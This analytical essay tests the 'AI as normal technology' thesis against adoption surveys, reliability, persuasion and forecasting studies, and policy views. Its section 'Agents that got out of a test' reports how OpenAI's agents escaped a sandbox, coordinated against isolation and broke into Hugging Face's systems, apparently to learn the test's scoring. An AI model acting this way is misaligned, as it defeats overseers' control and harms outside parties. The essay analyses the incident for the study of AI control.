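| How will strong AGI arrive? | Progress speeds up dramatically once AI automates AI research | Through a slow feedback loop with the real world, not in a laboratory |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close automated research is | Little about how easily AI can do the job |
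| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| Will people still outperform AI at work? | At virtually nothing after strong AGI | At many jobs, for at least 50 years |
| Can control replace alignment? | For weaker systems only | Other safeguards will help to manage the effects of deployment |

The two sides agreed on many policies. Both considered alignment unsolved and wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They supported independent audits during and after training, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether one could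 happen.

Some of the agreement is nearly a matter of definition, since AI that still lacks some human ability leaves something for people to do. If both sides expect much the same world until about 2029, ordinary experience before then won't show which is right, and the best early evidence should come from how much AI speeds up AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor did write that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

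### Slow change that is still abnormal

Oliviahelens accepts much of the forecast about speed but thinks it is beside the point. She argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones, and that the slowness of institutions is evidence only about institutions. Earlier technologies helped people act on the world with their minds, while AI imitates the mind itself, so she doubts that it belongs in the same class as electricity. She also argues that even if every past prediction of a complete break was wrong, that doesn't prove that none will come, because the same reasoning would have ruled out each of the largest changes in history until it happened.

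The word "normal" also fits poorly with what Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect. In the joint statement they say that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as machines came to do most physical ones. When machines took over physical labour, people moved to cognitive work, and it is less clear where they would move next. A company whose chief executive mostly passes on an AI system's decisions would satisfy the thesis as long as she could overrule it, yet few people would call that arrangement normal. Oliviahelens gives some weight to the reply that people will pay more for what another person has made, but she points out that television has largely replaced bards.

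Narayanan and Kapoor replied that "normal" never meant mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw, and chatbots had already produced some, such as artificial companions and the delusions called "AI psychosis". They pointed out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was very accurate about the technology of the early 2020s but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he conceded. The reply clarifies what they meant, but it leaves the thesis with little basis for predicting those effects.

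### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, thinks that the debate has centred on how fast AI will change things and whether it will pursue aims of its own. He also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about the social and political consequences. He proposes comparing large language models with markets and bureaucracies, an approach he developed with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans.

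The comparison comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who described markets and organisations as ways of processing more information than any person could. A baker who sees the price of flour rise uses less of it, without knowing that a harvest failed abroad. The price condenses what thousands of people know into one number and discards the detail. A bureaucracy does something similar when it sorts citizens into categories. Farrell and his colleagues think language models do this for written and visual culture, producing usable summaries of what enormous numbers of people have expressed.

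Such summaries are useful partly because they leave things out, but they can hurt people who don't fit them. An applicant whose case matches no box on a form already has this problem, and may have it again when a chatbot explains the rules. One critic objected that a market produces a single number and an election produces a winner, while a language model can do almost anything. Farrell replied that bureaucratic categories also serve many purposes.

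Farrell denies that his view is a midpoint between the two camps. Following Shalizi, he argues that the "Singularity", a sudden break after which the old rules no longer hold, has already happened. It was the Industrial Revolution, and electrification, computers and AI continue it. On this account, a technology spreads slowly because people fight over who will gain from the change. In the theory of implementation lags, this conflict gets less attention than retraining and new routines. Farrell offers no forecast, and he concedes that the social sciences are not ready to do the work he wants from them.

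### Refusing the word

Audrey Watters, who writes about education and technology, objects to the label's effect on people who hear it. In a November 2026 talk, she recalled that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, named for AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and asked what had changed before they called AI normal. She does not believe the products had begun to work as promised, and suggests that people had grown used to the deception.

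Watters also rejects the prophets of doom, because their story gives technology all the power to act and leaves people none. But she thinks "normal" belongs to another story, in which science leads inevitably to progress. She counters that story with the work of the historian David Noble, who found that corporate and military interests shaped the automation of American industry after the Second World War. Noble also found that engineers anticipated what the powerful wanted so that they could practise their profession.

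Watters allows that her reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they consider AI mundane, and they reject technological inevitability as firmly as she does. They mainly disagree with her about what people should do with their freedom to choose. The joint statement calls the spread of AI through the economy "generally good", and Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about how to manage that spread well, whereas Watters wants schools, among others, to be able to refuse AI.

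*AI is Manna for Writing Studies* uses the same phrase for nearly the opposite purpose. It asks teachers of writing to view AI as normal technology so that they can draw on decades of scholarship about writing and its tools, and adds that this does not mean normalising AI. Watters could reply that most people encounter the phrase without that qualification.

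## How fast AI has spread: measurements from 2023 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that people who disagreed about AI's future also disagreed about what they could already observe, such as how fast it was spreading. One reason is that people measure its spread by counting different things, such as users, firms or hours of work.

The largest numbers come from the AI companies. Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. These counts don't show how much of people's work involves AI, so economists have relied on surveys.

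### From users to hours of work

In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which they defined as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor took their estimate that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours from this survey.

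The range is wide because people reported their use in broad categories. A worker might say she used AI on some workdays, for between 15 minutes and an hour a day. In a five-day, 40-hour week, that could mean anything from one day at 15 minutes (0.6% of her hours) to four days at 59 minutes (9.8%). The economists added up the lowest and highest possible hours for all workers, including the 76% who reported none.

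To estimate the effect on productivity, the economists took five studies in which AI had made people between 14% and 56% more productive at particular tasks, with a median of about 25%. They multiplied this median by the share of hours to get the gain that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, from 0.125% (0.5% × 25%) to 0.875% (3.5% × 25%). The economists called this calculation "extremely speculative" because small studies may not represent ordinary work.

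The survey has continued, and the economists have revised their early figures upwards. The next table combines their own figures with those in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure | August 2024, as first published | Start of the revised series | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 39% | 45% | 62% |
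| Workers who use it for their jobs | 28% | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 24% | 28% | 39% |
| Working hours assisted | 0.5% to 3.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | Not reported | 1.6% | 2.2% |

On a consistent basis, the figure rose 17 percentage points to 62% in 2026, less than the 23-point difference from the 39% published in 2024.

The last two rows imply that workers save about 21 minutes for every hour they spend with AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI saved 1.62% of all working hours in early 2025 and 2.16% a year later. If workers had spent all the extra time on equally productive work, that year's productivity growth would have been about half a percentage point higher, or roughly a quarter of the usual American rate.

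This is faster than Acemoglu expected. His main calculation implied that AI would save about 1.2% of the economy's labour costs over ten years (4.6% of tasks × 27%). But his figure relies on savings measured in experiments, while the survey relies on workers' own estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI. Workers who finish a task early may also produce nothing else in the time saved, and then their firm's output per paid hour doesn't change.

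### Broad but shallow use

From August 2025, Bick, Blandin and colleagues also asked people which parts of their jobs they did with AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they showed each worker the ten most important tasks in her occupation, according to the O\*NET database. Workers marked the tasks they performed, then those for which they regularly used AI. Nearly 14,000 workers took part over four waves of the survey.

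In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers used AI. Adoption exceeded 70% in only 16% of occupations and for no individual task. Among workers who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI to do it, the highest share for any task. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks, present menus to customers or collect specimens from patients.

These results can be used to check the exposure scores from the debate over whether AI is a general-purpose technology. The scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on which set is used. The predicted adoption rate for medical secretaries and administrative assistants was 61%, but only 16.8% used AI. They handle sensitive records, so privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes may have held them back. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used AI, about twice the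 predicted rate. In general, workers with more freedom over how they did their jobs found more uses for AI than the scores predicted.

AI companies also publish reports on how people use their products, based on conversation records. Bick and colleagues compared their own survey with data from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and found that no two of the four agreed closely (every correlation was below 0.4). A program that classifies conversations can detect that someone is editing a document but usually not that she is a lawyer preparing a contract, so it groups many different jobs into a few generic categories. Over 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4% of workers have occupations that include this task. Company records also exclude people who don't use AI, so they can't show how far it has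 spread within an occupation.

### Why fewer firms than workers use AI

The share of businesses that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 3.7% in December 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, put the share at about 18% at the end of 2025.

Part of that increase comes from a change in the survey question. Late in 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function, so more firms could answer yes. But adoption was rising quickly before then, by 68% in the year to September 2025.

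At about the same time, 41% of workers in the Bick survey said they used generative AI for their jobs. The share of firms using AI can be lower than the share of workers using it, because small and large firms count equally and large firms use AI more. Bick and colleagues found this effect far too small to explain the gap, and inferred that many people were using AI at firms that had not officially adopted it.

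Their 2024 data show that employers still matter a great deal. About 27% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI, and 83% of those workers used it, compared with 7% of the rest. Roughly four in five of the people using AI at work therefore had an employer who encouraged it. Some employers may have been responding to what their staff were already doing, but the figures fit the view that organisations, and not only individuals, determine how fast AI spreads.

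Surveys of workers also disagree. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, one worker in four used generative AI on the job. The Bick survey recruits from an online panel, whose paid members may be keener on technology than average. But its figures for ChatGPT have matched those of a survey that chose addresses at random and included people without internet access. The gap between 25% and 41% is as large as the growth either survey would record in two or three years, so comparing an early figure from one with a later figure from the other could make adoption appear to stall or jump.

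### Jobs and pay

A technology can spread widely before it affects employment. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that 27% of Danish workers in exposed occupations were using ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. In 2025 they linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers to official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of 11 occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

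Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported in August 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI became widespread. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Critics pointed out that interest rates had risen and a boom in technology hiring had ended in the same period. The researchers allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, but a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners first, and their adjustment would not capture that.

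The two findings are compatible, because an average over all workers can hide losses among the few who are looking for a first job. Both also depend on how well researchers identify exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and other economists have used AI companies' conversation records for this purpose, but Bick and colleagues think such measures are probably inaccurate. If researchers misclassify some occupations, a real effect could look smaller than it is.

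### Electricity, the personal computer and the internet

To compare technologies fairly, Bick and colleagues counted the years from each one's first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC of August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The next table adds electric motors, counted from Edison's first sales of power in 1882.

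| Technology | How far it had spread | What a new user needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 39% of adults after about 2 years (45% as revised), 62% after 3½ | A free account and a device most people already owned |
| Internet | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 | A computer and a connection |
| Personal computer | 20% of adults after 3 years, nearly 70% after 22 | A machine costing more than $1,500 |
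| Electric motors | Under 5% of factory power after 17 years, 53% after 37 | Wiring, motors and often a new factory layout |

Generative AI has gained users faster than the computer or the internet did. Bick and colleagues attribute its lead over the computer to use outside work, where cost and portability matter most. In the original data, adoption at work looked similar, with 28% of workers using AI in its second year and 25% using a computer in 1984, the third year of the IBM PC. AI may have been ahead at work too, because the 1984 survey asked about any computer, which would include a terminal connected to the firm's mainframe.

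Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that AI might still be behind the computer in hours of use. The 1984 survey recorded only whether people used a computer, not for how long, so nobody can check their suspicion with these data. In 2024 about a quarter of people who used AI at work used it for an hour or more on the days they used it, and another quarter for less than 15 minutes.

The figures for electric motors measure share of use rather than number of users, so the closest comparison is with AI's share of working hours. That share had reached 6.3% after three and a half years, more than motors had reached after 17 years. The two measures aren't equivalent, because a motor supplied all the power for the machine it drove, while a person working with AI may still do most of the task. Even so, the early spread of AI does not look slow beside that of electricity.

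### Ordinary adoption at an unusual speed

Vinsel argued to a conference of historians in November 2026 that AI is an ordinary technology. Vinsel described adoption as a social process that begins with the spread of information and continues with learning. Hype encourages people to experiment, and a few early users show others what is possible. Everyone else tries the product, keeps it if it works and otherwise forgets about it, though most people wait until it is easy to use and its purpose is obvious. When managers impose a tool on their staff, Vinsel counts the managers as the adopters.

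The survey evidence fits this description well. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs made them likely to use it were also more likely to use it outside work. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, and that once people have made that effort in one part of their lives, they find it easier to use AI elsewhere. The early users of generative AI also resembled those of the computer. In both 1984 and 2024, about 40% of workers with a degree had adopted the new technology, compared with 20% of those without one. Only the difference between the sexes had reversed, with more women than men using computers at work in 1984 and more men than women using AI in 2024.

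However, people could go through the stages Vinsel describes in two years or in twenty. His account is a good reason to doubt that AI has changed how people decide what is useful, but it doesn't show that adoption has been slow.

Those who think the spread of AI is unusual can point to its breadth as well as its speed. In 1984 more than 90% of workers in computing and mathematical occupations used a computer, compared with fewer than 10% in most manual and personal service jobs. By August 2024, 22% of manual workers used generative AI. AI products also improve after people adopt them. Someone who opened a ChatGPT account in 2022 could use far better models in 2026 without adopting a new product, whereas an IBM PC bought in 1981 was the same machine three years later.

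The most serious objection to calling the spread slow is that hours of use may be the wrong measure for an agent. Survey respondents report how long they spend using AI, so a programmer who spends five minutes briefing an agent and leaves it to work for six hours might report five minutes. Such a survey could miss more work as agents get better at working alone, though how much this matters depends on whether people can leave them unattended.

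### Reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set had 165 general research tasks, which involved work such as browsing the web and reading files. The second simulated airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

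Following practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them in twelve ways.

| Dimension | What it means | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result each time | They ran every task five times |
| Robustness | It copes when conditions change | They reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats |
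| Predictability | Its confidence is a good guide to its success | They asked it to rate its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | Its failures do limited harm | Another model looked for broken rules, such as wrong refunds, and graded their severity |

One measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

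In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply. Among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Agents coped well with technical faults, but some did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Newer agents' stated confidence matched their accuracy better on average, but on the research tasks it was no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

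The contrast with accuracy comes partly from how the researchers defined reliability. They wanted a measure that would not rise automatically with accuracy, so an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, and the most accurate scores 0.85. A customer would find the more accurate agent far more useful than that small gap suggests. The study also covers only two kinds of work. After the first version appeared, the researchers corrected the consistency formula and stopped agents from looking up the answers to the research tasks online, but the general pattern remained.

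Coding assistants spread quickly despite their mistakes because a programmer can check the work before using it. An agent that issues refunds unsupervised needs to be much more dependable. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes situations, and running without supervision. But the study did not test whether unreliability keeps people from using agents, and workers might hold back for other reasons, such as privacy rules or habit.

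In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *New Paper* that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if reliability kept rising at a constant rate. They expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think an agent would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before its unpredictability stopped mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work. An airline agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make 100 mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, ten at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%.

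## The normal-technology thesis against the evidence of 2026

Besides slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in April 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also expected people to keep AI systems under control. By the end of 2026 there was evidence on each of these claims, and some on a possibility they had discussed only briefly, that AI might take over the research that improves it.

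### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive in text conversations than every group of people they tested it against. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

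The persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
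| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

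The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well for both people and AI, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, against 12 for the restricted version. Accuracy mattered less, and participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

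This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that very little real work rewards speed the way chess does, because persuading a stranger by text apparently does reward it. They can fairly reply that the AI was no more persuasive per word than a good debater. But nobody who uses AI to campaign or sell has a reason to slow it down.

The first three experiments measured opinions, but the prediction was about actions. In the fourth, participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more.

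Whether this counts as acting against one's own interests depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. Subtracting the comparison group's donations leaves only the giving that the conversation caused, which partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about earlier donation tests, that many people give willingly. The donor does end up poorer, but £1 was about five minutes' pay at the study's rate, and someone who gives it to a children's charity may be glad she did. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted evidence that AI could talk a person into something dangerous, and Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation "consequential but low-stakes".

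Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

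The prediction, as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, has therefore not been refuted, mainly because nobody has tested it at high stakes. But the evidence weakens their reasoning. They thought trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, but none of the 275 people in the first two experiments convincingly beat the AI's average. The result also lends limited support to Scott Alexander's suggestion that AI's owners could talk officials out of inconvenient laws. The support is limited because the participants were paid volunteers dealing with strangers, while officials usually hear from lobbyists they already know.

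### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The AIs that win such contests are mostly programs built around one or more language models, rather than plain chatbots. These programs search for news, divide the question into parts and combine several forecasts.

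A win in an open competition is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because entrants choose how many questions to answer and compete as individuals, whereas the two were most confident about trained people working in teams. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likened recent tournament placings to "exhibition results". Even so, he had changed his mind within a year and now thought AI was close to the best human forecasters.

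In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had made a stronger claim. ForecastBench is a continuing test. Software generates some of its questions from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, built by the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on the market questions.

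The superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the 2024 group had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters owe much of their accuracy to discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is directly relevant to the prediction. *Not So Fast* also doubted that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, needed much judgement.

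Metaculus has run the closest test of the prediction. In some seasons it puts the same questions to a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, before anyone knows the answers. Many earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters relied on events that had already happened, and information about the outcomes can leak into such tests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research. The comparison is scored so that zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the bots did worse.

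| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, found ten professionals still ahead of the top ten bots, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

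AI had not outperformed a trained human team by the end of 2026, so the prediction holds, but by a much smaller margin than in mid-2025. Later results will matter more than this tie. If people are near the limit that chance imposes, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, bots should catch up and then stay level, but if the limit is higher, bots should overtake them. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to suggest either outcome.

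AI's strength in forecasting resembles its strength in persuasion. The *Telling the Future* forecaster wrote that a model could do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He said that for one question, an AI agent had read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. He once thought that hard-to-quantify judgement gave people a lasting advantage, but he came to suspect that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long.

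People can use AI to improve their own forecasts, and the prediction allowed for their use of simple automated tools. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. Top forecasters now routinely use AI for research, so a tie between professionals and bots in 2026 partly reflects the professionals' own use of language models.

Officials often need conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI had done significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Experts thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on them, but nobody had a current measurement.

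### Agents that got out of a test

The evidence on control is harder to interpret. In the best-documented incident, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

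On one reading, this is the kind of failure that the normal-technology thesis expects. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted safeguards outside the model, such as restricted access and monitoring, and never claimed that models would behave well by themselves. In July those safeguards were inadequate, but engineers know how to build better ones. The agents were pursuing their assigned task by means their owner would have forbidden, like the paperclip-fetching robot in the 2025 essay. The failure happened during a test, and people discovered it and intervened. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan holds a more dismissive version of this view. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he said that human extinction from AI was about as great a danger as an alien landing.

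The incident can also be read the opposite way. OpenAI knows these systems as well as anyone and had every reason to take care, because it was deliberately testing dangerous skills, yet its barrier failed. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. Their argument assumed that an organisation would notice misbehaviour early, on minor tasks. In this case hundreds of copies cooperated, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them. If several hundred agents can get round a barrier together, an owner also learns little about safety from observing one agent's behaviour.

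I would be wrong to treat these readings as equally supported on every point.

Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents sought anything beyond a better score, which favours the first reading. The slow detection favours the second, because monitoring was supposed to make control possible without trusting the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor moved partly towards the second reading in September 2026, when they conceded that controlling agents was not a solved problem. If the same failure happened again after OpenAI had strengthened its barriers, it would be strong evidence against their remaining optimism.

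### AI doing AI research

Anthropic's figures suggest that much of AI research is already automated. In May 2026 Clark, its co-founder, said Claude wrote the majority of the company's code, and Anthropic later put the May figure at more than 80%. He thought people often slowed the systems down. He forecast that by December 2028 AI would be able to design its own successors, and compared such a system to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head.

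The share of code that a model writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. A company can produce far more code without learning much more, and Clark reported that people at Anthropic were spending more of their time checking what the agents did. The figures also come from a company that sells the product.

Narayanan described a more independent test in his July 2026 keynote. His team gave agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that other researchers had spent months on but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answer online and the researchers who knew the problem best could judge the work. Kirgis and colleagues published two such case studies that month. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results both times. A second attempt at one of the problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,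 had much the same outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the findings in August in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

These are only two cases, and newer models followed within weeks. But the results fit Anthropic's figures better than they first appear to. Agents can do research tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that runs, but they are bad at deciding what is worth trying and what a result means. Narayanan expects this pattern to last. He thinks near-term self-improvement could make AI much faster and cheaper, but that creativity will lag because nobody knows how to test for it. He also says that people can sleep on a problem and return with a better way of thinking about it, and that current systems cannot.

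*AI 2027* doesn't need AI to be creative at the start, because its scenario begins with automated programming. Neither the case studies nor the share of code measures the progress multiplier that its forecast depends on.

### "Unless and until"

In the keynote, Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from past ones. He then argued that even recursive self-improvement would not put everyone out of work.

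His argument separates four things that people often run together, and he maintains that none of them implies any other:

- **Recursive self-improvement** can mean anything from software that tries out small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which has existed for years, to AI that replaces the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve the field.
- **Humanlike AI** would match people across many mental abilities, including creativity.
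- **Economically transformative AI** is, in his view, already possible with existing models. Poor reliability, unwritten professional knowledge, regulation and the work of connecting AI to other systems hold it back, and he expects these to take a couple of decades to overcome.
- **Superintelligence** would far exceed people, but many tasks have limits that thinking cannot remove. Nobody can forecast the exact weather a year ahead, and a medical trial may take 10 to 15 years.

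He compared the confusion to explorers using one name for all the islands of Hawaii. This does no harm while they are far away, but they need a name for each island as they get close.

The separation is useful because someone who hears that a laboratory has achieved recursive self-improvement can now ask which version the laboratory means, and whether anything has changed in hospitals or law firms. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because *AI 2027* claims that self-improvement would probably cause the rest, not that it implies the rest. Better AI would not shorten a medical trial much, but it might well be more reliable, or write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, and Narayanan lists both unreliability and integration as barriers.

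He also said that the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure themselves, had not really started, even in software engineering. Anthropic, by Clark's account, is at least a partial exception, since it was already forming smaller teams and changing whom it hired. AI companies are the most likely to restructure early, so this example shows that some firms can move fast but not how many will.

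The condition makes the thesis clearer by specifying something that would overturn it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor put a similar admission in a footnote. Stating it in the opening of a keynote is more candid and shows listeners which evidence to watch.

Limiting the forecast to a future without a discontinuity also concedes a good deal. The original essay was a prediction about the foreseeable future, and its opponents' main claim was that a discontinuity would interrupt that future. They could largely accept a forecast that holds only if there is no discontinuity, as the joint statement of November 2025 had already shown. Any surprisingly fast change could also be counted as the discontinuity, in which case the framework could never be shown to be wrong. The remaining dispute is over Narayanan's second claim, that self-improvement in a laboratory would not quickly transform the economy,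 which depends on the barriers outside the laboratory.

Wider audiences may not hear the condition about self-improvement. On 9 October 2026 Narayanan appeared on the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*, in an episode called "Intelligence Isn't Power". The title refers to the 2025 essay's argument about power and intelligence. According to the programme's summary, he argues that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for society to have "a road map to deal with it". The summary does not mention self-improvement.

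Narayanan gave no measurement for judging when the discontinuity had arrived. The joint statement comes closer to giving one, because its test is whether strong AGI arrives within a decade.

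## What each framing asks of governments

The joint statement's test could take until 2035 to settle the dispute, and governments have to write laws and budgets before then. Their choices depend partly on what they think is scarce. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, most countries are short of people and firms that can use it well, so governments should train them. If AI may become an agent that nobody can control, time before the next model is short, so governments should slow the companies building it.

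### Spreading a technology versus inventing it first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies pay off mainly through wide use, so they help countries with good *skill infrastructure* overtake others. By this he means the schools, training and technical standards that let ordinary engineers adapt a technology to their own trade. For these technologies, he rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries early and collecting the profits before its rivals catch up.

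His main evidence is three historical cases.

| Period | Where rivals were strong | Who gained most | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | France had excellent elite scientists | Britain | Many mechanics could build and adapt iron machinery |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany led in chemicals | United States | It trained mechanical engineers widely and standardised machine parts |
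| Late twentieth century | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips | United States | It trained more software engineers and used computers more widely |

In the second case, Ding gives more credit to machine tools and interchangeable parts than to electricity, which reached most factories later. He also compared countries statistically and found that those with better training in software engineering tended to use computers more widely.

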